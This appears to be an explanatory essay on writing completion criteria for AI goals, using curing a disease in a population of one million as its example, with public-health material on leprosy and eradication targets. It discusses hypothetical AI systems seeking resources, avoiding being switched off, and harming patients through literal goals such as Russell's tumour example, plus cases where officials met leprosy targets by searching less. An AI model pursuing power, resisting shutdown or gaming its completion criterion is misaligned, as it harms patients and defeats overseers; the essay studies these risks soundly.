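# Specifying satiable goals for AI systems, with curing a disease in a population as the example

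## What a satiable goal is and why a designer would want one

A satiable goal is a goal that an agent can meet in full, after which more work on it gains nothing. Filling a bath to a marked line is a satiable goal, but getting rich isn't for most people. The difference matters in artificial intelligence because people now give AI systems whole jobs to do unsupervised. A system working alone needs a completion criterion, which is a stated condition under which the task counts as done and work on it should stop. The marked line is the criterion for the bath, but it is surprisingly hard to write one for most things people care about, such as ridding a population of a disease.

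Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long argued that advanced AI endangers humanity, use the desire for oxygen to explain "satiable" in *Can the AI be satisfied*, on If Anyone Builds It, their book's website. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface but stops caring about air once there is some to breathe. Hardly anyone keeps a growing stockpile of oxygen canisters at home. The desires for wealth and the acclaim of one's peers are much harder to satiate.

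### Utility and maximisers

A goal, in the sense used here, is a standard by which an agent (anything that chooses actions) ranks the ways the world could turn out. A utility function turns the ranking into numbers: it is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Plans rarely have certain results, so the agent also needs a score for plans. The usual one is expected utility, the average utility of a plan's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For a plan $\pi$ and outcomes $o$,

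$$EU(\pi) = \sum_o P(o \mid \pi)\, U(o).$$

Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to any world in which a certain disease is gone and 0 to any other. A plan with a 90% chance of success then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and a plan with a 91% chance has 0.91. A maximiser, which is an agent that picks the plan with the highest expected utility, would pick the 91% plan even if it cost a hundred times as much, because this utility function doesn't include cost.

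Real systems may not work like this. Drexler (2019) points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that the utility-directed agent began as an idealised model of human decision makers. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) takes up the wider argument discussed below, cautions that artificial agents may not fit the model well either. It is still useful at the design stage because it shows exactly what a stated goal rewards when nothing else restrains the agent.

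In these terms a goal is satiable if some reachable outcome $o^*$ has $U(o^*) \ge U(o)$ for every other outcome $o$. The usual example of a goal that isn't satiable is "make as many paperclips as possible", where utility is the number of paperclips and one more is always better. Because matter is finite, even this goal technically has a best outcome, but the agent can get there only by turning everything within reach into paperclips. A satiable goal can also be dangerously large. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an AI might be content with a single galaxy and still leave nothing for the people who lived where it started.

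Yudkowsky's narrower concept of a Task limits the size of the goal. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, defines a Task as a goal that an advanced AI can satisfy as fully as possible while working on only a bounded region of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "As many paperclips as possible" meets none of these limits, because it covers all paperclips anywhere, at any future date, and more effort always makes more of them. "Prevent as many cases of this disease as possible" has the same problem, since it covers people not yet born. "See that nobody in this town has the disease on 1 January" comes much closer. Even with that goal, a maximiser may keep working after it has succeeded, as in Yudkowsky's example of an enchanted broomstick that floods a workshop while making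 sure a cauldron is full.

A system may have several goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that combining a satiable goal with an insatiable one makes the whole insatiable, because the agent can put every spare resource into the insatiable goal. A system with a bounded assignment may also have unbounded internal processes. Arbital gives the example of a subprocess that tries to improve memory efficiency as far as possible. A good completion criterion therefore bounds the assignment, but the designer still has to show that the rest of the system is bounded.

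Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* uses "satiating" in a related but different sense, to mean giving an AI some of the things it has come to want by accident, where these wants are easy to satisfy, so that it has less reason to work against its developers. A satiable goal, by contrast, is one the designer sets on purpose.

### Genies, Sovereigns and the case for limited orders

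In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted advanced AI systems by how they take direction. A Genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A Sovereign acts in the world on its own to pursue aims that may be very long-range. According to *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's guide to that part of the book, even an AI quietly doing an office job on its own initiative would count as a Sovereign. The guide also reports Bostrom's view that the line between the two is fine and that each could more or less emulate the other. They differ in how they are controlled far more than in what they could ultimately do.

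A Genie could in principle receive an open-ended order. Yudkowsky's version, described in Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, receives only orders of limited scope that it can finish with bounded effort and resources. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual work. The entry gives several reasons to think a task-directed system is easier to make safe than a Sovereign.

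The system can ask its users questions before and during a task, and users can review the result before requesting another task. Asking helps only when the system detects that something is ambiguous. *Superintelligence 15* raises a related worry about a system that describes its plan in advance for approval. Any description of a large plan leaves most of it out, and a system that misunderstands its users cannot identify which details would alarm them.

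A system with a bounded task also needs only enough ability to carry it out, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Yudkowsky, in *Limited AGI*, puts the principle as "don't run the search", meaning that the designer avoids a dangerous computation altogether rather than having to ensure that it gives a safe answer. It is hard to limit a system's ability this way because greater ability helps with nearly every goal, so the incentive to acquire it arises throughout the system and the designer would have to deal with it in each place.

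That obstacle is a case of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An AI told to eliminate a disease has a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes, and a reason to acquire laboratories and computers. An AI told to make paperclips or calculate digits of pi would also have reasons to stay on and acquire resources. Bostrom allows that an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it has no easy way to acquire resources or has rivals of similar power. A satiable goal ought to further weaken the incentive to expand, since past a certain point more resources no longer improve the outcome. It does not remove the incentive, because, as Bostrom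 adds in a footnote, even an agent asked for 32 paperclips could find uses for more resources if it could get them without any sacrifice.

Researchers disagree about how much danger follows. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and the much stronger claim that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad's example is that money would help most people with most of their aims, but few rob banks, because they also care about other people and the law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests Bostrom's thesis with decision theory and finds that even an agent with randomly selected desires is biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its desires as they are. A completion criterion makes power less useful to the system, and Thorstad's example suggests a second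 safeguard, since the system's other values can rule out taking power even when it would be useful.

Arbital's last reason is the most relevant to writing a criterion. It is hard to specify "cure cancer" so that the system doesn't kill patients or cause other damage along the way, but it is probably harder to give the system a full account of everything people value. The designer of a Sovereign needs something like that full account because the system will keep making decisions of every kind, whereas the designer of a Genie needs only the part relevant to the current order. Arbital estimates that building a Genie instead of a Sovereign might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

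One drawback is that the owners of a powerful system that does whatever it is asked next will always be tempted to misuse it. With a Sovereign, this temptation falls mainly on the people who build it, during development, whereas a Genie's owners face it every time they give an order. Even a criterion that perfectly defines the end of one task does not affect who chooses the next.

### Christiano's objection

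In the discussion under *Task-directed AGI*, Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the training of AI systems on human feedback, objects to having people actually supply each of the Genie's short-term objectives. Christiano writes that insisting on real instructions "seems to buy you relatively little safety at a great cost". Christiano's alternative is an "act-based agent", which predicts the instruction a person would give and acts on the prediction.

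If people must take part in every medium-term and long-term decision, the demands on their attention soon make the system impractical. The problem gets worse when they need advice from other AI systems that are also waiting for human decisions. Christiano argued that asking people adds little safety over predicting what they want, because its only advantage is avoiding wrong predictions, and wrong predictions about people are mostly harmless. Even a crude model of a user is enough to predict that the user would not order their own death. Christiano also doubted that a system could obey an instruction like "do no harm" unless it could already predict what its user would regard as harm.

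Yudkowsky's first reply compared a different pair of systems, a cautious Genie that submits its plans for checking and a Sovereign that works out for itself what is good in the long run. Yudkowsky thought it quite plausible that the Genie would be much easier to build safely, but left some probability that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything one specifies, in which case the Genie would be almost as hard. Christiano answered that this was not the comparison at issue. On the comparison Christiano meant, Yudkowsky argues that a system can learn to avoid needless side effects, and to report the large ones it expects, without being able to predict human judgement in general. For example, it could make a burrito even if it couldn't predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society.

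Christiano proposed a "pseudo-genie", which starts as a Genie that is safe when people oversee it, then replaces nearly all the consultations with predictions of what the people would have answered. He claimed that such a system fails catastrophically only if it predicts wrongly or if the original Genie would also have failed. Yudkowsky (2015) largely accepted this but disagreed about how accurate the predictions would be. To put his arithmetic in a medical setting, suppose an overseer would call a halt at about one review in every hundred. A system that always predicts the most likely answer would predict "carry on" every time, so it would never halt, even though each prediction is reasonable on its own.

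Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the subject the next year in the comments on *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016). Christiano wanted to turn nearly all such problems into learning problems, so that a system would learn that big side effects are bad from people rejecting them. He considered it an empirical question which parts would be hard to learn. Yudkowsky replied on Arbital that he worried the evidence to settle that question might arrive only at the stage where a mistake is fatal. He did not object to trying both approaches in parallel.

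Most of this does not count against a satiable goal. Christiano's objection is about who issues the orders, and a system that predicts its orders can predict limited ones. The objection about the burden on people does still apply, to a degree that depends on the size of the order. People who approve every drug trial and every district's vaccination schedule bear the full burden Christiano describes, while those who give one large order with a good criterion are needed only at the beginning, at the end, and for whatever the criterion fails to cover, so a large order depends heavily on its criterion.

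### Disease D in a population of one million

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a well-known example, which Thorstad quotes, of a medical order going wrong. People ask a superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has induced tumours in every living human being, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Finding a cure is a goal the system can complete, but "as quickly as possible" causes the harm because it always makes a faster plan better. The people also didn't specify which trials were acceptable.

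Thorstad put the scenario to GPT-4o, which was by then far from the best model available. It refused to consider giving people tumours, citing the unnecessary harm. This gives some support to Christiano's expectation that systems will pick up the conditions people leave unsaid. But the test was easy because the question explicitly mentioned the tumours. An agent running a real research programme would have to notice the harm in its own plan without anyone pointing it out.

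A smaller goal makes the gaps easier to examine. Suppose an AI system is instructed to "cure disease D in population P", where P has one million people. Some of them have D on the first day, doctors can diagnose it with a test that sometimes errs, and no reliable treatment exists yet. The example doesn't specify whether D spreads from person to person, because several answers depend on it. The criterion would have to settle the following questions before anyone could say that the system had finished.

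- The end state. "Cured" could mean that nobody has symptoms, that nobody carries the cause of D, or that new cases have fallen below some rate.
- Who and where. P could be the million people alive on the first day or whoever lives in the area on the last. Births, deaths and migration pull these apart. If the criterion counts only living cases, the death of every patient satisfies it.
- The proof. Someone has to choose the tests, the number of people to examine, and whether the system may report on its own success.
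- The confidence required. Certainty is out of reach: a test that wrongly flags one healthy person in a thousand would produce about 1,000 positive results in P after D had gone.
- The permitted means. Compulsory treatment, quarantine, risky trials and the purchase of every hospital in the region might all raise the chance of success.
- What happens afterwards. D could come back a year later, and the system might by then have shut down, handed over to a health service, or stayed on watch.

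The answers constrain one another. Clinic records may be enough to count people with symptoms. But to show that nobody carries D without knowing it, the system would have to test hundreds of thousands of people who feel well, and some of them will refuse.

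## Choosing the end state: what counts as a cured population

The instruction "cure disease D" could mean several different goals, and the AI system would stop work at a very different point for each.

| What "cure D" might mean | When work would stop in P |
|---|---|
| A treatment exists | When trials show that a treatment works, even if nobody outside the trials has had it |
| Every patient has had an offer of treatment | When the last known patient has had one, including patients who refuse and patients whom the treatment fails |
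| Cases are below a threshold | When fewer than 100 people have D, if the threshold is one case per 10,000 people |
| Nobody falls ill | When new cases reach zero, although some people may still carry the cause of D |
| The infection is gone everywhere | When nobody in the world has it, which the system can't bring about by working only in P |

Leprosy, a bacterial infection that damages the skin and nerves and can cause disability, shows how far apart these goals are. Doctors have had a reliable treatment, a combination of antibiotics, since 1982. *Hazards of setting targets to eliminate disease* (Lockwood, Shetty and Penna, 2014) gives its cure rate as 98%. An AI system told to find a treatment would have finished that year, in 1982. The World Health Organization (WHO) supplies the drugs free, so a system told to offer treatment to every known patient would also have had a fairly easy job.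 Yet countries reported 172,717 new cases in 2024, according to WHO's *Global Health Observatory*. WHO accepts in its fact sheet *Leprosy* (2026) that finding and treating patients has not been enough to stop the disease spreading. One reason, according to *Leprosy* (Lockwood and Suneetha, 2005), is that people may infect others long before they are diagnosed.

### The public-health hierarchy

Public health has a standard vocabulary for these differences. It comes from the Dahlem Workshop, a 1997 meeting on the science of eradication, whose five levels Dowdle sets out in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*:

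- Control: deliberate efforts bring cases, illness or deaths down to a "locally acceptable level". Dowdle's example is diarrhoeal disease.
- Elimination of disease: new cases of the disease fall to zero in a defined area, as with tetanus in newborn babies.
- Elimination of infection: new infections with the agent that causes the disease fall to zero in a defined area, as some regions have achieved with measles and polio.
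- Eradication: new infections fall to zero worldwide and permanently. Smallpox is the example.
- Extinction: the agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory. Dowdle has no example.

If the end state is control or either kind of elimination, the measures that brought the numbers down have to continue, and they can stop only once the disease is eradicated. A country without measles still has to vaccinate its children as long as other countries have measles.

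Unless D exists only in P, a system working there can achieve at most elimination of infection. Someone must then keep vaccinating and watching for new cases, which makes a completion criterion awkward to write. The designer therefore needs to separate the state the system must bring about from the work of preserving it, and to assign that work to someone.

Even specialists find the vocabulary confusing. A small group that included Dowdle met in Atlanta in June 1998 and suggested dropping the word "elimination", partly because many languages don't distinguish it from "eradication". In their *Post-Conference Small Group Report*, Cochi, de Quadros, Dowdle and colleagues also considered the phrase "elimination of the disease as a public health problem" imaginative but imprecise. They preferred the terms "control", always with a number attached, and "regional eradication", where measures could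 end once there was no risk of the disease returning from outside the region.

Their proposal did not catch on. *Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases* (Khawar, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 55 documents, most of them from WHO, and found nine different goals for 27 infectious conditions. One of the nine corresponds to eradication on the Dahlem scale and two to elimination. The other six, including "elimination as a public health problem" and "end of disease epidemic", are degrees of control. Eleven of the conditions had more than one goal. Only smallpox and leprosy had fully met any global goal, and the goal met for leprosy was a degree of control.

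A goal's name can also imply a different end state from its numerical target. Khawar and colleagues report that England has a goal of "ending HIV transmission" by 2030, with a target of fewer than 100 new cases a year. An AI system that followed the target would stop while people were still becoming infected, whereas one that followed the name would continue until transmission ended.

Guinea worm, a parasitic disease, shows how the choice of end state affects when a programme can stop. According to a WHO press release carried by allAfrica (2026), there were 10 human cases worldwide in 2025, or about one for every 800 million people. A programme aiming for control would have declared success long ago, but work on Guinea worm continues because the goal is eradication.

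### How WHO chooses its numbers

A goal that allows some cases to continue needs a number. Three of the targets that Khawar and colleagues list look like this when applied to P:

- Trachoma is an eye infection that can turn the eyelashes inwards and eventually blind people. WHO counts it as eliminated as a public health problem when fewer than 0.2% of people aged 15 or over have inturned lashes and fewer than 5% of children have the active inflammation. If 700,000 people in P are 15 or over, nearly 1,400 of them could have inturned lashes when the system stopped.
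- For cervical cancer the figure is 4 new cases a year per 100,000 women, or about 20 a year if half of P are women.
- Tuberculosis has several. Countries with a lot of it "end the epidemic" at fewer than 10 new cases a year per 100,000 people, which is just under 100 a year in P. Countries with little of it eliminate tuberculosis as a public health problem at fewer than one case per million, so P could have no cases at all in most years.

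The target for tuberculosis therefore varies by a factor of 100 depending on where P is. This is partly because WHO defines some goals as a percentage fall, such as 90%, so where a country ends up depends on where it started. Khawar and colleagues also list the conditions for calling a disease a public health problem. Two of them are that the disease does a lot of harm and that something can feasibly be done about it. The second requires a judgement about what is practical before anyone picks a number.

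The tuberculosis target for high-incidence countries also depends on hoped-for technology. Bhatia, Enoch and colleagues (2019), in *Setting targets for HIV/AIDS*, explain that the plan behind it assumed incidence would fall by 10% a year until 2025 and by an average of 17% a year afterwards, with the help of new drugs and a vaccine. The worldwide rate had never fallen by more than 1% or 2% a year. Many people carry the bacterium for decades before it makes them ill. Even if all transmission stopped now, there would still be more than 10 new cases per 100,000 among these people in 2050, which is above the target. An AI system with this criterion and no means of treating the silent infections could stop all transmission in P and still not meet the criterion.

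The journal printed a *Corrigendum* (2023) to the review by Khawar and colleagues because they had used "threshold" and "target" interchangeably when "target" was correct throughout. A target is something people choose, whereas a threshold sounds like a property of the disease.

### The leprosy target

In 1991 the World Health Assembly, WHO's decision-making body, resolved to eliminate leprosy as a public health problem by 2000. It defined elimination as a prevalence (the share of people who have the disease at a given time) of less than one case per 10,000 people. In P, that means fewer than 100 patients. Rinaldi (2005) explains in *The Global Campaign to Eliminate Leprosy* that the count covered only patients receiving treatment.

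Supporters of the threshold expected that below one case per 10,000, transmission would stop and leprosy would gradually die out. If they had been right, this would have been an excellent completion criterion, because the disease would then have disappeared without further effort. But Lockwood and colleagues call the choice of number arbitrary and unsupported by mathematical modelling, and South Africa was still finding new patients decades after it fell below the threshold in the 1920s.

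The number of patients on a register depends on how long each of them stays there. Roughly,

$$\text{patients on the register} \approx \text{new patients per year} \times \text{average years on the register}.$$

Suppose 80 people in P develop leprosy every year and each takes drugs for 24 months. About 160 patients will be on the register at any time, or 1.6 per 10,000, so P misses the target. If doctors shorten the course to 12 months, the register falls to 80 patients, or 0.8 per 10,000, and P counts as having eliminated leprosy, even though 80 people still develop it every year.

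WHO shortened the course for the more severe form of the disease from 24 months to 12, which Lockwood and Suneetha point out halves the prevalence figure for that group. They also note that countries counted the patients on their registers on 31 December, so the annual figure left out anyone who began a six-month course early in the year. It also left out patients with a single skin lesion who received a single dose. There may be good medical reasons for a shorter course, so the count could become misleading without anyone cheating.

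The number of leprosy patients fell from an estimated 12 million in 1985 to 0.6 million in 2002. In May 2001 WHO announced that the world had met the target. According to Lockwood and Suneetha, WHO reached that result by dividing the number of patients by the combined population of every country that had reported even one case. New cases, however, rose from 560,646 in 1994 to 804,357 in 1998, then fell to 513,798 in 2003, according to Rinaldi. Piet Feenstra of the Royal Tropical Institute in Amsterdam told Rinaldi that prevalence fell mainly because people were removed from the registers, treatment became shorter and, in some countries, diagnosis became more accurate. Feenstra did not think reduced transmission caused the fall.

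Individual countries still had to meet the target, which put pressure on the people who looked for patients. Lockwood and colleagues describe how this happened in India, which had a prevalence of 5.2 per 10,000 in 2000 and received a new deadline of 2005. India stopped actively searching for new cases and relied on voluntary reporting. In 2005, WHO directed programme managers to stop screening patients' households and not to register people with a single lesion. India's detection rate fell by 75% between 2003 and 2005, and the country met its target. A national survey of 15 million people in 2010 found about 2.5 new cases per 10,000, which suggested that up to half of India's cases were going unreported.

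Brazil appeared to meet the target in 2005 because its count for 2004 left out the patients detected between October and December, who were not yet on the register. Adding them raised the total from 38,423 to about 51,000, and Brazil had to withdraw its claim. By then the undercount had led to a shortage of drugs.

Worldwide, detection of new leprosy cases fell by more than 60% between 2001 and 2005. *The Missing Millions* (Smith, van Brakel and colleagues, 2015) considers three explanations. Leprosy might have become rarer, but it takes years to appear after infection, and the paper's model predicts a decline of only about 4.4% a year even in a good scenario. Doctors might have been diagnosing too many people before 2001. This could account for some of the peak during the intensive campaigns of the late 1990s, but not for the steady figures of the decade before. The paper considers it most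 probable that health services stopped looking as hard for cases once they had declared elimination. It estimates that more than 2.6 million cases had gone undetected by 2012.

That estimate is the gap between the model's forecast and the reported figures, so it can be no more accurate than the forecast. Two other kinds of evidence support the explanation. Surveys in India and Bangladesh found many untreated patients. *A comparison of three types of targeted, community-based methods* reports that the share of India's new patients who already had visible deformities or severely impaired sight rose from 1.87% in 2005 to 4.61% in 2015, which would be expected if doctors were reaching people later.

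The campaign still did a great deal of good. Health workers found and treated more than 13 million people between 1982 and 2002, and Bhatia and colleagues observe that none of the more careful leprosy targets since then has attracted money as well. The designer of an AI system has less need of a slogan and can use a duller, more complicated criterion.

WHO replaced the target in 2007 with one based on disability. Its newer framework, described in *Global leprosy (Hansen disease) update, 2024* (2025), builds up from districts to countries and ends with surveillance after elimination. India still meets the old target. Its prevalence was 0.57 per 10,000 in 2024–25, according to *Grade 2 Disability in Leprosy in the Post-Elimination Era*, but *Leprosy Lingers In India's Pockets* (Jyoti, 2026) reports 91,783 new cases there in 2025–26.

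An AI system instructed to bring the register in P below 100 could succeed in all the same ways, by shortening the course of treatment, removing names from the register, or ending visits to villages. Lockwood and Suneetha recommend counting new cases instead, because the length of treatment doesn't affect that number. But the number of new cases in India also fell when people stopped looking for them. The designer has to specify the amount of searching along with the number of cases, and should not let the system search less.

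### Who belongs to P

The size of the area over which the rate is measured matters almost as much as the threshold. If 60 of P's million people have D and all live in one valley of 20,000, the rate is 0.6 per 10,000 across P, which is under the leprosy threshold, but 30 per 10,000 in the valley. Something similar happened in Malawi, which reached the leprosy target nationally at the end of 1994. *Burden of leprosy in Malawi* describes how foreign support then declined, the programme got worse at finding patients, and high numbers of cases were still occurring in some districts. A designer can guard against this by requiring every district to meet the threshold separately, as WHO does for tetanus in newborns.

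Migration is another difficulty, because if P is a place, someone may arrive with D the day after the system finishes. WHO's goals for measles and malaria deal with this by requiring zero endemic or indigenous cases, meaning cases caught locally, so a traveller who arrives with measles doesn't undo a country's success. The same rule would suit D if it is infectious. But someone would have to decide where each patient caught the disease, and a system could finish sooner by classifying doubtful cases as imported. Leaving migrants out of the count would also be a poor reason to leave them untreated, and the designer can still have the system care for them.

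Births keep changing who is in P. Tetanus bacteria live in soil, so every newborn needs protection, which is why Dowdle lists neonatal tetanus under elimination of disease and not of infection. WHO's threshold is less than one case per 1,000 live births a year in each district. With 20,000 births a year, P could have up to 19 cases and still pass, provided every district stayed below the threshold. The designer could instead define P as the million people alive on the first day. The task would then have a natural end, but it would not include protecting children born later.

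People who carry the cause of D without knowing it are the hardest to classify. Lockwood and Suneetha cite a survey in an Ethiopian district where leprosy patients had been receiving the drug combination for 16 years. About 5.9% of villagers had the bacterium in their noses, mostly without any sign of illness. At that rate, P would contain 59,000 carriers. Counting them as cases would leave the system with a great deal more work, because it would have to treat tens of thousands of healthy people with drugs that most of them will never need. But if they don't count, the system may finish while carriers can still give rise to new cases. Leprosy can take up to 20 years to appear, so a criterion that ignores carriers needs a long waiting period to be trustworthy.

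Some people who have had D no longer count as cases but still live with its effects. A leprosy patient leaves the register after the last dose, but nerve damage can last for life, and many former patients need special shoes and treatment for ulcers. A system that had cured every infection in P might therefore leave thousands of people disabled by D, and they might disagree with a designer who called this a success. Some patients may also not want the end state that health officials have in mind. Staples (2024), in *From leprosy to ground zero*, found that people affected by leprosy in India were ambivalent about elimination, because it seemed unrealistic and threatened them with a loss of identity.

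### Diseases that are not infectious

Dowdle notes that the definitions of control and elimination also work for non-infectious diseases. Eradication doesn't apply to them, because there is no infectious agent to remove from the world. Suppose D is a cancer that arises from random mutations, and 300 people in P develop it every year. The system discovers a treatment that cures each patient in six months. By the formula for the leprosy register, about 150 people in P will have D at any given time for as long as P exists. Better treatment can shorten each case, but only prevention can reduce the number of new cases per year.

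"Nobody in P has D" is then a bad criterion, since the system may never meet it or may meet it only briefly by chance. A rate is better, and WHO uses one for cervical cancer even though a virus causes nearly all cases and a vaccine exists. The criterion could also describe the treatment service instead of the disease, for example by requiring that everyone who develops D starts effective treatment within a month of diagnosis. This is a maintenance goal, meaning a goal to keep up a state over time. It has no end date unless the designer adds one, for example by having the system build the service, run it for two years and hand it over. Or the designer could settle for an achievement goal, which the system meets once it reaches a state, even if that state doesn't last. For example, "fewer than 150 patients on 1 January" would still count as met if the number doubled by February.

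### Is "enough" only a convention?

A population can nearly always be a little healthier, which raises the question of why any particular number of cases should count as low enough. Philosophers have debated the general form of this question as the problem of satisficing, which means accepting an option because it is good enough instead of looking for the best one.

Michael Slote defends a strong version. In an example that Schmidtz (1992) discusses in *Rationality within Reason*, someone selling a house takes the first satisfactory offer, although they could wait a few days for a higher one without risk or other drawback. Slote thinks this can be rational just because the seller has modest wants. Similarly, he describes a woman who wants to be a really fine lawyer like her mother, but does not want to be the best lawyer she could be. It seems odd to call either of them irrational.

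But suppose the seller receives two offers at once, one for $200,000 and one for $210,000, and would prefer the larger. Both are satisfactory. Schmidtz argues that the seller can't justify taking the lower offer by saying it is satisfactory, because the other is too. Philip Pettit had made the same point earlier, arguing that whatever makes the better option better is also a reason to choose it. I find no good reply to this in the case of disease. A plan that leaves 90 people in P ill and a plan that leaves 40 ill both meet a threshold of 100, but if they are equal in cost and risk, nobody could defend choosing the first by pointing to the threshold.

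Schmidtz nevertheless thinks that satisficing is often rational as a rule for when to stop searching. People have many goals, and time spent looking for a slightly better house is time they can't spend on the others, so they settle for a good enough house to make their lives go better as a whole. Health services face a similar choice. The cost of preventing each further case rises as a disease becomes rare, and Dowdle stresses that money for elimination has to come from other uses. Stopping at 100 cases of D may be right if the next nurse would do more good on a maternity ward. On this view, the threshold depends on what else the resources could do, so the right number changes when circumstances do. Schmidtz's house-hunter might reasonably decide that the original standard was too low after finding a satisfactory house within five minutes. Likewise, if someone invents a cheap vaccine for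 D, the threshold should be lower than 100 cases.

This makes satisficing look like maximising that takes more into account. Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, accepts that many of the usual examples are just that. Tenenbaum argues that a general permission to choose anything above some threshold is implausible, since nobody has a reason to pick worse ice cream at the same price. But most human aims are vague and take a long time to carry out. Someone who intends to run a marathon hasn't decided exactly when or how fast, and there is no precise point at which a cake becomes edible. Tenenbaum holds that maximising is impossible for aims like these, so an agent has to work with some idea of what is acceptable. "A healthy population" looks like an aim of this kind.

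Schmidtz borrows an example from John Pollock in which an immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves every day for ever. Whatever day the owner chooses to drink it, the next would have been better, yet never drinking it is the worst choice of all. The owner should therefore pick a date, such as New Year's Eve, even though the exact date is arbitrary. Similarly, a goal of curing D needs a threshold, even though the exact figure of one case per 10,000 is arbitrary. The comparison is imperfect because the wine's owner loses a little pleasure by stopping early, while stopping early with D leaves particular people ill.

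A related debate about sufficiency concerns those people. In "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987), Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is that each person has enough, not that everyone has the same. In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, but only forty units are available. If everyone got an equal share of four units, all ten would die, whereas giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. The threshold of five units is set by what a person needs to survive, not by convention.

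Frankfurt's "enough" applies to individuals, which counts against using a rate for all of P. The 99 people who still have D when the system stops don't have enough health just because a million others do. A criterion closer to Frankfurt's idea would require treating every patient in time to prevent lasting harm. The main difficulty is that a threshold for each person can distort priorities, just as a threshold for the population can. If the system gets credit only for patients it brings above the threshold, it will earn the most credit by treating the mildest cases first and may never treat the worst.

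A threshold seems to be more than a convention when something changes at that point, as when a patient survives or an infection can no longer sustain itself. The leprosy campaign thought it had found a threshold below which the infection would die out. For most diseases, the difference between 101 cases and 99 is only two people, so the number is a convention, and whether it is sensible depends on what else the effort could achieve. Lockwood and colleagues conclude that health officials should review targets regularly and amend them when they prove wrong. For D, someone other than the system therefore needs the authority to change the number and needs to know why the designer chose it.

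## Proving that the goal has been reached and will stay reached

Suppose the designer chooses an end state in which nobody in P carries the cause of D, and the AI system reports that the last known patient has recovered. It may be too early to stop, because other people could be infected without knowing it, and even if nobody is infected today, a visitor could bring the infection back next year. The completion criterion therefore has to state what evidence would show that D is gone from P, and how long P has to remain free of it.

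### Goals to reach and goals to keep up

How long P must stay free of D depends on whether the system only has to reach the end state or also has to maintain it. "Nobody in P has D on 1 January 2030" is an achievement goal, while "nobody in P has D from 1 January 2030 onwards" is a maintenance goal.

Researchers who build software agents mostly work with achievement goals, according to *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017). The paper defines a goal as a list of conditions and a number for how much meeting them is worth. In its example, an agent plans the response to an earthquake. One of the agent's goals, running a hospital, is worth 25 points and has three conditions: medics are present, they have water, and they have medicines. The definition doesn't include how long the conditions must hold, so a designer who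 wants the hospital to stay open for weeks, as most people would expect, has to add that.

### What a finite record can prove

Temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time, can express the difference exactly. Computer scientists use it to specify what a program should do. Let $p$ stand for "nobody in P is infected". Then $F\,p$ means that $p$ is true now or at some later time, and $G\,p$ means that $p$ is true now and always will be. The combination $F\,G\,p$ means that from some time on, $p$ is always true.

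Suppose that someone keeps a perfect monthly record of who is infected. However long they keep it, the record is finite, and this limits what it can settle:

| Statement | Formula | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ at some time | $F\,p$ | Yes, with one clear month | No |
| Always $p$ | $G\,p$ | No | Yes, with one infection |
| From some time on, always $p$ | $F\,G\,p$ | No | No |
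| At some time, $p$ for 36 months in a row | $F\,G_{\le 36}\,p$ | Yes, with 36 clear months | No |

The goal in the third row is awkward because no record could ever show that a system had achieved it or failed to. An infection in year 10 proves that D had not gone for good by year 9, but D might still go for good in year 11.

Eradication has this form, since Dowdle defines it as a "permanent" reduction to zero. Health officials replace it with something like the fourth row. They declare a disease gone only after a set waiting period without detected cases. This replacement is weaker because it covers a limited time and only detected cases, which may not be all the infections there were.

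It is still a reasonable replacement for some diseases, because people know more than the record contains. If D passes only from person to person, nobody in the world has it, and no laboratory has kept a sample, then nobody can catch it again. "Always" then follows from facts about a single day, and the waiting period only has to establish those facts. But P isn't the whole world, so zero infections in P today doesn't guarantee zero tomorrow. And if D is a cancer that arises from random mutations, a long run of months without cases would just be luck.

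### Waiting periods in use

| Disease | Minimum wait | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 2 years after the last known case | Active searches for cases, and visits by independent commissions |
| Polio | 3 years without wild virus in any country of a region | Surveillance of a set standard, and secure storage of samples |
| Malaria | 3 years without a locally caught case | A health system able to stop malaria from returning |
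| Measles | 12 months without endemic transmission | High vaccination coverage, fast investigation of suspected cases, and identification of strains |

The polio rules come from *Polio Certification*, by the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI). The measles rules come from *Measles and Rubella Elimination Regional Monitoring and Re-Verification Commission*, by the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which is WHO's office for the Americas. "Endemic transmission" means a chain of infection keeps going inside the country. A brief outbreak started by a traveller doesn't count.

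The waits differ partly because some infections are easier to notice than others. Measles gives nearly everyone who catches it a rash, so it can't spread for long without somebody noticing. Most people infected with polio have no symptoms. Among people with no immunity, type 1 poliovirus paralyses about one in 200 of those it infects, type 3 about one in 1,000 and type 2 about one in 2,000. Hundreds or thousands of infections can therefore occur between one case of paralysis and the next.

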